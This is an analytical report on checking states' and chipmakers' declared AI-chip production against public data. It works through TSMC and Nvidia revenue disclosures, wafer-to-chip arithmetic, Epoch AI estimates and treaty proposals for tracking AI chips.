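# Checking chipmakers' production declarations against public and commercial data

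## What a chip production declaration would say and how AI chips are made

A chip production declaration is a formal statement by a state or company of how many AI chips it made in a given period. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are the data-center chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. No state files such declarations today, because no treaty requires them. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements to limit AI development, most of which depend on tracking the chips.

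A party to such an agreement could declare less than it made. Inspectors inside the factory might notice, and so might someone outside it working from company accounts, analysts' estimates of capacity, customs and equipment records, dismantled chips and serial numbers. Investors and market researchers already estimate chip output in this way because output affects share prices.

### Why a treaty would count chips

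Training a frontier AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that can be counted. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred tracking these chips from the factory to searching for the data centers where they run. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and only a small fraction hold AI chips. Developers are also learning to split one training run across several sites, so they may soon be able to use a few modest data centers instead of one huge one. The newest AI chips, by contrast, are made in fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

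A year later Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Under Article V, each party would give the treaty's technical body a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers.

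Article VI deals with chips that have not yet reached a data center. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, until someone installs it in a declared facility. A factory that nobody can monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's Executive Council could also cap annual production, so that no country builds up a stockpile and then withdraws.

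Scher and colleagues leave the definition of an AI chip and the methods of monitoring to an annex, and Article VI sets no form for a declaration. Some declaration of output still seems unavoidable, because a cap on production means little unless the parties agree on how much each produced, and a register of installed chips would miss any chip that never reached a registered site. Scher and Thiergart describe two parts of such a declaration, a registry of production facilities and chain-of-custody papers for components as they move between firms. A usable declaration would probably also list, for each factory and quarter, the wafers started and finished, the dies that passed testing, the packages completed and their serial numbers, and the firms that took delivery.

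Plenty of proposals want something of the kind. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight and found production tracking in six of them, but inspections of chip factories in only three and production caps in two. By their count, then, half of the proposals would track production without any stated right to walk into the factory. (MIRI's draft is among these, though its annex could add one.)

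Even with inspections, a declaration would need an outside check, because a state can show inspectors every chip on its list but cannot easily show that the list is complete. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. It says verifiers usually start from what a state has declared and run separate efforts to detect what it left out. They also use the fact that computing power is finite, so the more of the world's chips they can account for, the fewer remain for hidden uses.

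That last argument fails if the total is wrong, and Harack and colleagues concede in a footnote that secret chip production would make it wrong. They argue that this risk is limited because money and skilled people tied up in known factories are not available for secret ones. That makes a hidden factory harder to build, but hidden factories are already the less likely form of cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert plant for frontier AI chips today, given the size and complexity required. The argument doesn't cover a known factory that makes more chips than its owner declares, since the same money and engineers produce both the declared and the undeclared chips.

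Intelligence agencies could look for such a factory's surplus, but a government that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out. Harack and colleagues expect some governments to stay silent for that reason. A government can cite public records, such as a company's annual report, without exposing an intelligence source.

### One chip from design to sale

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, makes a convenient example because it has a single large processor die. (A die is one chip cut from a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many at once.)

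Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no factory that could make it. There are no chips to count at the design stage, but the design determines most of the numbers an outsider will need later, such as the area of the die, the number of dies in a package and the amount of memory beside them. Nvidia publishes some of these numbers, and a laboratory can measure others on a chip it has bought. Nvidia also tells investors roughly when to expect a new product. In *Business*, the opening item of its annual report for fiscal 2026, it forecast the first production shipments of its Rubin platform for the second half of fiscal 2027, a period that began around August 2026.

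TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates contract chipmaking, then fabricates the dies. It counts the wafers it starts and the wafers it finishes. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at around 90 percent, and they think only two or three plants support the five-nanometer generation of manufacturing technology behind most AI chips. Several outsiders have partial information about this step. TSMC's shareholders get its wafer revenue for each generation every quarter, the Dutch firm ASML knows where it has installed its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and Nvidia knows how many wafers it bought. But the same production lines also make phone processors, so a plant's total output includes wafers that aren't for AI chips.

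SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that keep the processor supplied with data. A memory factory would count its output in stacks or gigabytes, while outsiders mostly measure it in dollars. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to that research group's dataset on chip components, gives HBM supply in dollars because the published estimates of the whole market do. Customs officers can also see stacks made in South Korea, since these have to travel to Taiwan for the next step.

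That step is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's packaging method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that the processor die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that gives them short, dense connections. The unit is again the wafer, but a CoWoS wafer is a disc of interposers and has room for fewer packages than a logic wafer has dies. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so outsiders rely on analysts and the trade press, who quote it in wafers per month. One great advantage of checking packaging rather than fabrication is that phone chips use hardly any of the capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* reports that four AI chip designers took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025.

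Contract manufacturers mount the finished packages on boards and build the boards into servers, and the unit of counting can change again. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, holds 72 GPUs, each with two large dies, so "one rack", "72 chips" and "144 dies" can all describe the same product. A declaration that does not specify whether it counts GPUs or dies could be off by a factor of two even if every statement in it is true. The contract manufacturers report their revenue to shareholders, and the servers pass through customs on their way to the buyer.

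Nvidia sells modules, subsystems and whole racks, in part to server makers, integrators and distributors who pass them on. Outsiders see its revenue but have to work out the number of chips themselves. NVIDIA (2026) announced data-center revenue of $62.3 billion for the quarter to January 25, 2026, which includes networking equipment as well as chips. Google and Amazon are harder to track because they have chips made for their own data centers and may never record a sale. The outside firms that help them, such as Broadcom for Google and Marvell and Alchip for Amazon, keep their own accounts.

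### From wafers to chips

An outsider will often have an estimate of wafers and want a number of chips. The conversion is:

good chips = (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package) − packaging losses

Yield is the share of dies that work. Packaging losses are chips that fail during assembly, which often wastes good dies and expensive memory.

The number of dies on a wafer is a matter of geometry. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a standard approximation is:

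dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The expression πd²/4A is the wafer's area divided by the area of one die, which overstates the number of whole dies because rectangles cannot fill a circle. Subtracting πd/√(2A), the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, removes the dies that the round edge cuts through.

The H100's die measures 814 mm² and the wafer is 300 mm across. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives 86.8 dies, but 23.4 are lost at the edge, leaving about 63. The true figure may differ by a few because a real layout also loses some space to saw cuts and an unusable rim.

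Yield is much harder to determine, because foundries keep it secret. Assume that it is 80 percent and that packaging ruins 5 percent of the working dies. A thousand wafers carry 63,000 dies, of which 50,400 would work and about 47,900 would become finished H100s. The same wafers would produce about 35,900 chips at 60 percent yield and 53,900 at 90 percent. Even if an analyst knew the exact wafer count, the high estimate would be 50 percent above the low one. What counts as a working die also varies, since designers sell dies with faulty sections switched off, and how many faults to tolerate is partly a commercial decision.

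A chipmaker could hide chips by declaring a false yield within that range. A factory with a true yield of 80 percent might declare 70 percent and leave 6,300 working dies undeclared for every thousand wafers. Packaging would turn these into roughly 6,000 chips, enough for more than 370 clusters at the size threshold in MIRI's draft. The factory's declared wafer count would still be accurate. But it would have to find memory and packaging for the extra dies, which is a good reason to ask for figures at every step instead of wafers alone.

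### Capacity, production, shipments and stock

People who ask how many chips a country makes may get an answer about any of four quantities.

A plant's capacity is the most it could make. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate an upper limit on a plant's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. If the declared output is well below that limit, the plant may have been idle, made phone chips, or underreported its output. The limit alone isn't enough to determine which of these happened, but it does restrict how much the plant could have hidden.

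Capacity figures also tend to describe a single point in time, so an annual total depends on how it is calculated. According to Epoch AI's sources, TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Multiplying the middle of the later range by twelve gives 840,000 wafers for 2025. Assuming a steady climb between the two dates gives about 650,000, or about 190,000 fewer.

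Production is actual output, but its date depends on which manufacturing step is counted. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging and memory enter about eight weeks before the sale. On those assumptions, about 77 percent of the logic wafers behind one quarter's sales were finished in the previous quarter. A state that declares its fourth-quarter wafers and an analyst who works back from fourth-quarter sales are therefore counting mostly different wafers.

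Shipments are the chips a maker has delivered to customers. They can be well below production because undelivered chips accumulate in inventory. In January 2026, Nvidia held inventory valued at $21.4 billion at cost, made up of $3.8 billion in raw materials, $8.8 billion in half-finished goods and $8.8 billion in finished ones. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that the company held roughly 700,000 H200s, an upgraded version of the H100, at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once the United States allowed the exports. An honest production declaration would include all of those chips, but an estimate based on sales would miss them.

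Installed stock is the number of chips in place in data centers, and it is what MIRI's Article V register would record, at least for clusters above the threshold. Outsiders know it only in part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, while the data centers that Epoch AI has individually identified house just 15 percent of the total. To get from production to stock in one country, a verifier would have to fill in a whole account:

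stock at end = stock at start + production + imports − exports − retired chips − growth in unsold inventory

A production declaration supplies one term of the equation. A state could explain away a missing chip by counting it under any of the other terms.

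## What TSMC's monthly and quarterly reports reveal

TSMC is publicly traded, so it has to tell investors what it earned. Anyone checking a production declaration would probably start with those accounts, which are free and come out quickly. But the accounts are in dollars, while a declaration would be in wafers or chips.

### The reporting calendar

Taiwan's listed companies publish each month's revenue around the tenth of the following month (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). TSMC's one-paragraph report for August (TSMC, 2026) gave revenue of NT$514.81 billion, up 10.1 percent on July and 53.3 percent on August 2025, and a running total for the year, but no breakdown by product and no wafer count. October's revenue was a record NT$586.89 billion. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, credited both the season for new iPhones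 and demand for AI chips, but a monthly total doesn't show how much each contributed.

TSMC reports revenue monthly, so its quarterly total can be calculated before it presents its full results. Business Standard's *TSMC Q3 revenue surges 50% to $46.71 billion, beats market forecast* (2026) gave the third-quarter total on October 8, a week before the full results. Those results also divide revenue by process node (the technology generation, such as 3 nm or 5 nm) and by use. AI chips are counted under high-performance computing (HPC), which also includes general server processors and networking chips.

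HPC's share of TSMC's revenue rose from 55 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), to 68 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) give the figures for the two quarters in between.

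| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.7bn | $35.9bn | $40.2bn | $46.7bn |
| 2 nm, share of wafer revenue | – | – | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm, share of wafer revenue | 28% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm, share of wafer revenue | 35% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm, share of wafer revenue | 14% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| HPC, share of total revenue | 55% | 61% | 66% | 68% |
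| Smartphones, share of total revenue | 32% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Capital spending | $11.5bn | $11.1bn | $15.7bn | $13.8bn |

A fall in a process node's share of revenue is easy to misread as a cut in production. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the 5 nm share fell from 36 to 28 percent, but total revenue grew by 30 percent, so 5 nm revenue in dollars hardly changed.

TSMC also reports how many wafers it ships. Its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists 3.96 million for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 15.02 million for the year, with smaller wafers converted to their 12-inch equivalent. These totals include everything from the newest processors to cheap chips made with decades-old technology, so they can move in the opposite direction to AI production. Total shipments fell by 3 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of 3 nm wafers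 rose by 20 percent.

Finally, TSMC forecasts its own revenue. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports guidance of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the last quarter of 2026. Its forecasts have been too low this year. In January TSMC expected revenue to grow by close to 30 percent in 2026, and by October it expected about 44 percent. An outsider who used the January forecast to judge the year's output would have started about 10 percent too low.

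### How much of the revenue comes from AI chips

TSMC's executives occasionally give a figure for AI revenue. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, told analysts in January 2026 that AI accelerators had accounted for a "high-teens percent" of revenue in 2025. If that means 17 to 19 percent of the year's $122 billion, accelerators brought in between $21 billion and $23 billion, or about a third of HPC revenue.

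Wei did not define an AI accelerator on that call. In July an analyst asked for an update to the AI growth forecast, and Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, added a question about what the company's definition covered. Wei replied that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" but gave no number or definition. When another analyst asked how demand was split between AI chips and ordinary processors (CPUs), Wei declined to give a specific number.

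TSMC's definition of accelerator revenue greatly affects any wafer count derived from it. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025. By its own counts that would be around 345,000 wafers, worth $6 billion to $7 billion, which is less than a third of the $21 billion to $23 billion in revenue Wei described. Packaging could explain most of the difference. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, put advanced packaging at slightly over 10 percent of 2025 revenue, or a little more than $12 billion. If most of that was for AI chips and TSMC counts it as accelerator revenue, Epoch AI's estimate and Wei's figure nearly agree. An analyst who assumed that all the accelerator revenue was for wafers, at $17,500 each, would arrive at 1.2 to 1.3 million wafers, more than three times Epoch AI's figure.

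### From node revenue to wafers

Node revenue is a better starting point because TSMC reports it every quarter and nobody disputes what it covers. The calculation is:

wafers = (total revenue × share from wafers × node's share of wafer revenue) ÷ price per wafer

TSMC reports each node as a share of *wafer* revenue, which excludes packaging and other services. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Epoch AI puts 3 nm revenue at $8.01 billion. Since 3 nm had a 28 percent share, wafer revenue must have been about $28.6 billion, or 85 percent of total revenue. Applying the 28 percent to total revenue instead would give $9.4 billion and overcount the wafers by 18 percent.

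Dividing $8.01 billion by Epoch AI's central price of $20,000 gives about 400,000 wafers. Foundries do not publish their prices, however, and Epoch AI allows for anything from $17,000 to $22,000. The lower price gives about 471,000 wafers and the higher one about 364,000, a gap of 107,000 wafers in one quarter. (Elsewhere in the same methodology Epoch AI uses about $19,000, which would give 422,000.)

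For 5 nm, the node used for Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, revenue of $10.08 billion at $17,500 a wafer implies about 576,000 wafers. Even if the price were known, this estimate would have some error, because TSMC rounds each node's share of revenue to a whole percentage. A reported 35 percent could mean anything from 34.5 to 35.5 percent, a margin of about 8,000 wafers either way. With the yield and packaging losses assumed earlier for the H100, 8,000 wafers would make roughly 380,000 H100s.

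Wafer prices also change, which makes the latest revenue figures harder to convert into wafer counts. In January, Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20 percent in each of the previous two years. Huang agreed that the average would keep rising as new nodes came in, but gave no figure. Simpson's estimate can't be applied directly to 3 nm, because the average rises when customers move to more expensive nodes, even if no individual price changes. If wafers still brought in 85 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm revenue was about $13.1 billion. At $20,000 per wafer, that would be 655,000 wafers, 64 percent more than in the last quarter of 2025. If the price has risen to $22,000, it would be 596,000 wafers, an increase of 49 percent.

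Professional forecasters also misjudge TSMC's shipments and prices. S&P Global (2026) found that TSMC's wafer shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 4.8 percent above analysts' consensus and the average price was below it. Dividing actual revenue by the expected price would therefore have underestimated the number of wafers.

TSMC's published wafer total barely narrows the range of possible prices. By Epoch AI's count, 3 nm and 5 nm wafers together made up about a quarter of all wafers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025. Raising the 3 nm count from 400,000 to 471,000 would take 71,000 wafers away from the roughly three million on older nodes, and a change of a couple of percent in the average price of those older wafers would offset the loss.

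Currency conversion adds a smaller error. TSMC reports monthly revenue in New Taiwan dollars, while Epoch AI's wafer prices are in US dollars. TSMC's third-quarter revenue grew by 50.9 percent in New Taiwan dollars and 41.2 percent in US dollars. EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) converts October revenue to $17.81 billion, but it would be $18.46 billion at the exchange rate in TSMC's guidance. A verifier would have to fix the rate in advance, because otherwise an honest company's figures could appear to be off by a few percent.

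### A second estimate of the same wafers

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has published its own estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments. Epoch AI compared them with its estimates for 2025, which were higher in every quarter. The last column below shows the wafer price at which Epoch AI's revenue figures would give SemiAnalysis's wafer counts.

| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI, wafers | SemiAnalysis, wafers | Epoch AI higher by | Price that would reconcile them |
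|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $4.87bn | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Q2 | $6.03bn | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Q3 | $6.64bn | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Q4 | $8.01bn | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suggests that the cause may be its assumption that every 3 nm wafer sold for $20,000 throughout the year. TSMC sells several versions of the technology, and customers pay different amounts depending on volume, contract terms and how early they buy. If the true average price was above $20,000, dividing revenue by $20,000 overestimates the number of wafers.

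This is plausible, though it fits poorly with Epoch AI's own price range. In the first and third quarters, the price needed to reconcile the two estimates is above $22,000, and Epoch AI gives only a 5 percent chance that the price is that high. Either the range is too low, SemiAnalysis counted too few wafers, or some of the difference has another cause, such as the two firms assigning wafers to different quarters. Over the whole year the gap is about 8 percent, which is decent agreement for two outside estimates. Both could still be wrong in the same direction, especially if SemiAnalysis also worked from TSMC's revenue.

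### What the node totals can hide

Even an exact wafer count would include more than AI chips. TSMC says the uses of its 3 nm technology include phones, AI and other high-performance computing, cars, connected devices and the base dies of HBM stacks. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* names Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 series, both AI chips, as 5 nm products, but TSMC also makes other products on that node.

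Epoch AI's counts for the fourth quarter of 2025 add up to 976,000 wafers on 3 nm and 5 nm. If AI chips took a tenth of them, as Epoch AI estimates for the year, that is about 98,000 wafers. A factory that secretly raised this by half would need another 49,000, enough for about 2.3 million chips of the H100's size under the earlier assumptions. The total for the two nodes would rise by only 5 percent, well within the uncertainty about price. If the factory made 49,000 fewer wafers of something else, the total wouldn't change at all.

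Seasonal swings in demand for phone chips could hide such a swap. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 11 percent in the first quarter of 2026, or about $1.2 billion, which would pay for some 60,000 wafers at 3 nm. A move from phones to AI chips would still show in TSMC's figures by use, since the HPC share would rise as the smartphone share fell. A move from server CPUs to AI chips would not, because both count as HPC and use the same nodes. Wei said in July that TSMC was already working with customers to balance the supply of wafers between the two. He also said that AI agents were increasing demand for CPUs, and a chipmaker could plausibly cite this to explain HPC growth that really came from undeclared AI chips.

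The 10 percent figure is for 2025, and the share is probably higher now. When asked in April why TSMC was adding so much 3 nm capacity, Wei cited AI and high-performance computing. As AI chips take up more of a node's production, a large change in their number becomes harder to hide.

TSMC keeps its yields and packaging capacity secret and does not break down its output by customer and product. Its monthly and quarterly revenue covers the whole company, including an Arizona plant that has been in volume production since late 2024. A declaration by Taiwan alone would therefore be smaller than any estimate based on that revenue, and the United States would have to declare the rest. All of these methods also assume that the undeclared wafers appear in the accounts as sales, which they might not if a government were the customer.

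TSMC knows far more than it publishes. Wei told analysts in July that it follows the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in storage.

### What capital spending predicts

TSMC's spending on factories and machines is the earliest sign of its future output. TSMC spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January it budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, and in July it raised this to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

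Wei said in January that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the 2026 budget would contribute "almost none" to output that year and only a little in 2027. TSMC expects the main increase in 2028 and 2029. Its schedule for individual plants is more useful than the budget because it gives a node and a date. New 3 nm factories should enter volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half and in Japan in 2028. A verifier could ask questions if declared output did not rise after those dates.

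Output can grow a lot within a year without new factories. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm wafers, moving work between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines, and getting more wafers from existing equipment. It spent about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's count of 3 nm wafers then rose by 79 percent in 2025. Level spending still adds capacity every year, but nobody could have calculated the size of that increase from the budget.

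The amount of capacity a dollar buys also varies. Huang said that adding a thousand wafers per month costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and he expects the next generation to cost even more. Building abroad and general inflation raise costs further. A 50 percent larger budget could therefore add much less than 50 percent more capacity.

The most interesting part of the budget for AI chips is packaging, which TSMC combines with testing, mask-making and other items. Together they account for 10 to 20 percent of the 2026 budget, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion. That range is too wide for an outsider to estimate how many AI chips TSMC will be able to package.

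## Working back from chip designers' revenue to chip counts

Companies that design AI chips also publish accounts. Nvidia's are much more useful to a verifier than TSMC's, because most of Nvidia's revenue comes from AI chips. Dividing its AI chip revenue by the price of a chip gives an estimate of how many it sold.

Epoch AI's public dataset, *AI Chip Sales*, estimates chip counts for most of the industry. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates its release to January 8, 2026. Epoch AI uses the revenue method for Nvidia, Google and AMD, and relies more on company disclosures and other analysts for Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Its newest results reach the third quarter of 2026. The late January 2026 version covers sales through autumn 2025 and breaks them down by chip and quarter.

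### The calculation

An analyst starts with a company's revenue from AI chips, divides it among the models on sale, and then divides each model's revenue by its average selling price:

chips of one model = AI chip revenue × model's share of that revenue ÷ model's average selling price

Companies seldom publish a chip model's share of revenue or its price, so Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for every input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate. The results between the 5th and 95th percentiles form the 90% interval, which should have a 90% chance of containing the true number.

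Epoch AI draws its prices from a log-normal distribution, in which a price is as likely to be 1.2 times too high as 1.2 times too low. The middle of a price range is therefore its geometric mean, which is about $43,200 for a chip that sells for $38,000 to $49,000.

If the errors in the inputs are independent, they partly cancel. Errors of 10, 20 and 30 percent combine to roughly √(10² + 20² + 30²), or 37 percent, instead of adding up to 60. Most of the 37 comes from the largest error, so even perfect data on the other two inputs would only reduce the total to 30 percent.

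### One Nvidia quarter

Nvidia's data-center revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter from July 28 to October 26, 2025, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*. Nvidia splits this into networking and what it calls compute. Compute made up 84.5 percent of data-center revenue over the first three quarters of that fiscal year. Applying the same share to this quarter gives $43.3 billion in compute revenue. Compute also includes software and cloud rental, which Epoch AI puts at 1 to 4 percent of the total. Subtracting 2.5 percent, the midpoint, leaves $42.2 billion for hardware.

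Nvidia does not break this revenue down by model, but Epoch AI concludes from executives' remarks on earnings calls that the B300, the newer version of the Blackwell chip, accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue that quarter and the B200 for the rest. Epoch AI's unit counts imply that the older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) brought in about 5 percent of the total.

| Model | Revenue | Epoch AI's price range | Middle price | Chips |
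|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $2.1bn | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 | 82,000 |
| B200 | $13.4bn | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 359,000 |
| B300 | $26.7bn | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 | 619,000 |
| Total | $42.2bn | | | 1,060,000 |

Epoch AI's dataset has 300,000 Nvidia chips for October 1 to 26, which implies 1.05 million for the whole quarter if sales are steady, as Epoch AI assumes. The match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that the prices are right.

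Price is by far the largest source of error. Nvidia shipped 1.2 million chips if every model sold at the bottom of its price range, and 930,000 if every model sold at the top. Raising the B300's share of Blackwell revenue from two-thirds to three-quarters would remove only about 12,000 chips. Moving the software and cloud estimate across its whole range changes the total by about 33,000.

The price ranges come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by executives, which disagree. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI estimated that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a gross margin of 75 to 80 percent. For a rack of 72 chips, HSBC estimated $2.6 million and SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 million to $3.5 million.

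Epoch AI has also adjusted its prices to fit what Nvidia disclosed. Its *Changelog* (2026) reports that a bug had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the estimated number of Hopper chips above a total that Nvidia had announced, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back to nearly what it had been. That is sensible if the aim is the best estimate of sales, but a verifier could not do the same with a declaration, because a model adjusted to match the declared total cannot test that total.

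New chips make the problem worse for a while. Epoch AI noted in October 2026 that Nvidia had started shipping its Rubin generation but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. Estimating chip counts from the first quarters of Rubin revenue will require a price for a chip with hardly any sales history.

### What disturbs the Nvidia count

An analyst who forgot to subtract networking revenue would get about 1.25 million chips for the October quarter, nearly 200,000 too many. Nvidia reports networking and compute revenue separately, so this mistake is easy to avoid.

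Complete servers are harder to account for because they bring in more money per chip than the parts Nvidia sells to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The buyer of a complete server also pays for processors, power supplies and a case. SemiAnalysis's rack price works out at $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, and dividing B200 revenue by the middle of that range would cut the B200 count by a fifth. Epoch AI uses a lower price because part of the rack's price is counted in Nvidia's networking revenue, and because Nvidia earns nothing on components it didn't supply when another firm assembles the rack.

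The number of complete servers Nvidia sells is not public. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete servers brought in 20 percent of data-center revenue, which would put the share from parts other than GPUs below 10 percent. If Nvidia started selling more complete racks, its revenue per chip would rise, and an analyst who kept using the old price would overestimate the number of chips. An accurate production declaration could then look too low.

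Nvidia's China-only models also complicate the count because they sell for less. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia sold Chinese customers weakened versions of its chips, most recently the H20. An H20 cost about $11,400 in 2025, less than half the price of an H100. H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 would have meant roughly 400,000 chips, but dividing that revenue by the H100's price would give only 180,000. Two quarters later, H20 sales had fallen to $50 million, or about 4,400 chips, according to a statement by Nvidia's finance chief relayed by TrendForce, a market research firm.

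The H20 matters much less to a count of computing power. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with an H100's. An H20 counts as 0.15 and a B300 as about 2.5. A billion dollars buys 88,000 H20s or 23,000 B300s, but the B300s together have more than four times the computing power.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its quarters do not line up with the calendar. Epoch AI converts them by assuming that sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Its figures imply that Nvidia sold about 3,400 B300s a day until July 27, 2025, and about 6,900 a day from July 28. Real sales surely rose more gradually. An agreement could remove this error by letting each company declare its output for its own fiscal quarters, but the delay between making a chip and selling it would remain.

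The count also depends on which GPUs an agreement covers. In 2024 The Next Platform, a trade publication, used a model by Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers to make what it called a "wild guess" that chips with HBM and CoWoS packaging made up only about a quarter of the data-center GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2022, though most of the revenue. The rest were cheaper cards, which companies use for video and for running smaller AI models. Epoch AI counts sales of one such card, the L40, as zero, although one analyst had forecast sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. Its dataset therefore counts any L40 revenue in Nvidia's accounts as sales of a smaller number of H100s.

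### Google's TPUs

Google kept all its TPUs for years, so Epoch AI works back from Broadcom's accounts to chip counts. Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. It reports its AI chip revenue every quarter.

In fiscal 2024, Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion. Its executives said that 65 to 70 percent of AI revenue came from custom accelerators, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and the rest from networking. Because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on the board of Meta, the other main customer for custom chips, Meta disclosed its spending with Broadcom, which was about $987 million. Subtracting that leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, the same method starts with $20 billion in AI revenue and attributes 65 percent, or $13 billion, to custom accelerators. Epoch AI assigns around 90 percent of that to Google, or roughly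 $12 billion.

Subtracting other customers' revenue only works if the analyst knows who those customers are. When Broadcom announced a fourth custom-chip customer in September 2025, Counterpoint Research understood that OpenAI had placed an order of around $10 billion (*Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth Into 2026 and Beyond*). Three months later, Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, revealed that Anthropic had placed the order, and that it was for Google's TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). An analyst who had set the order aside as OpenAI's own chips would have left out as many as 830,000 TPUs, at $12,000 each.

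Broadcom now supplies more customers. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan said that Broadcom had delivered silicon to OpenAI and expected to start shipping to two more customers in late 2026. A quarter later, Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reported that he described growing shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. HSBC expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to fall to 78 percent in 2026. A production declaration would cover all of these chips whoever bought them, but an analyst still has to separate the revenue by customer because the customers' chips have different prices.

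No price list exists for TPUs. Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make from a bill of materials, a list of parts with a cost for each. The processor die's cost depends on the wafer price, the die's size and the yield. The memory's cost depends on its generation and the number of gigabytes. CoWoS packaging, the circuit board, power delivery and testing make up the rest. Broadcom's gross margin then turns cost into price:

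price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

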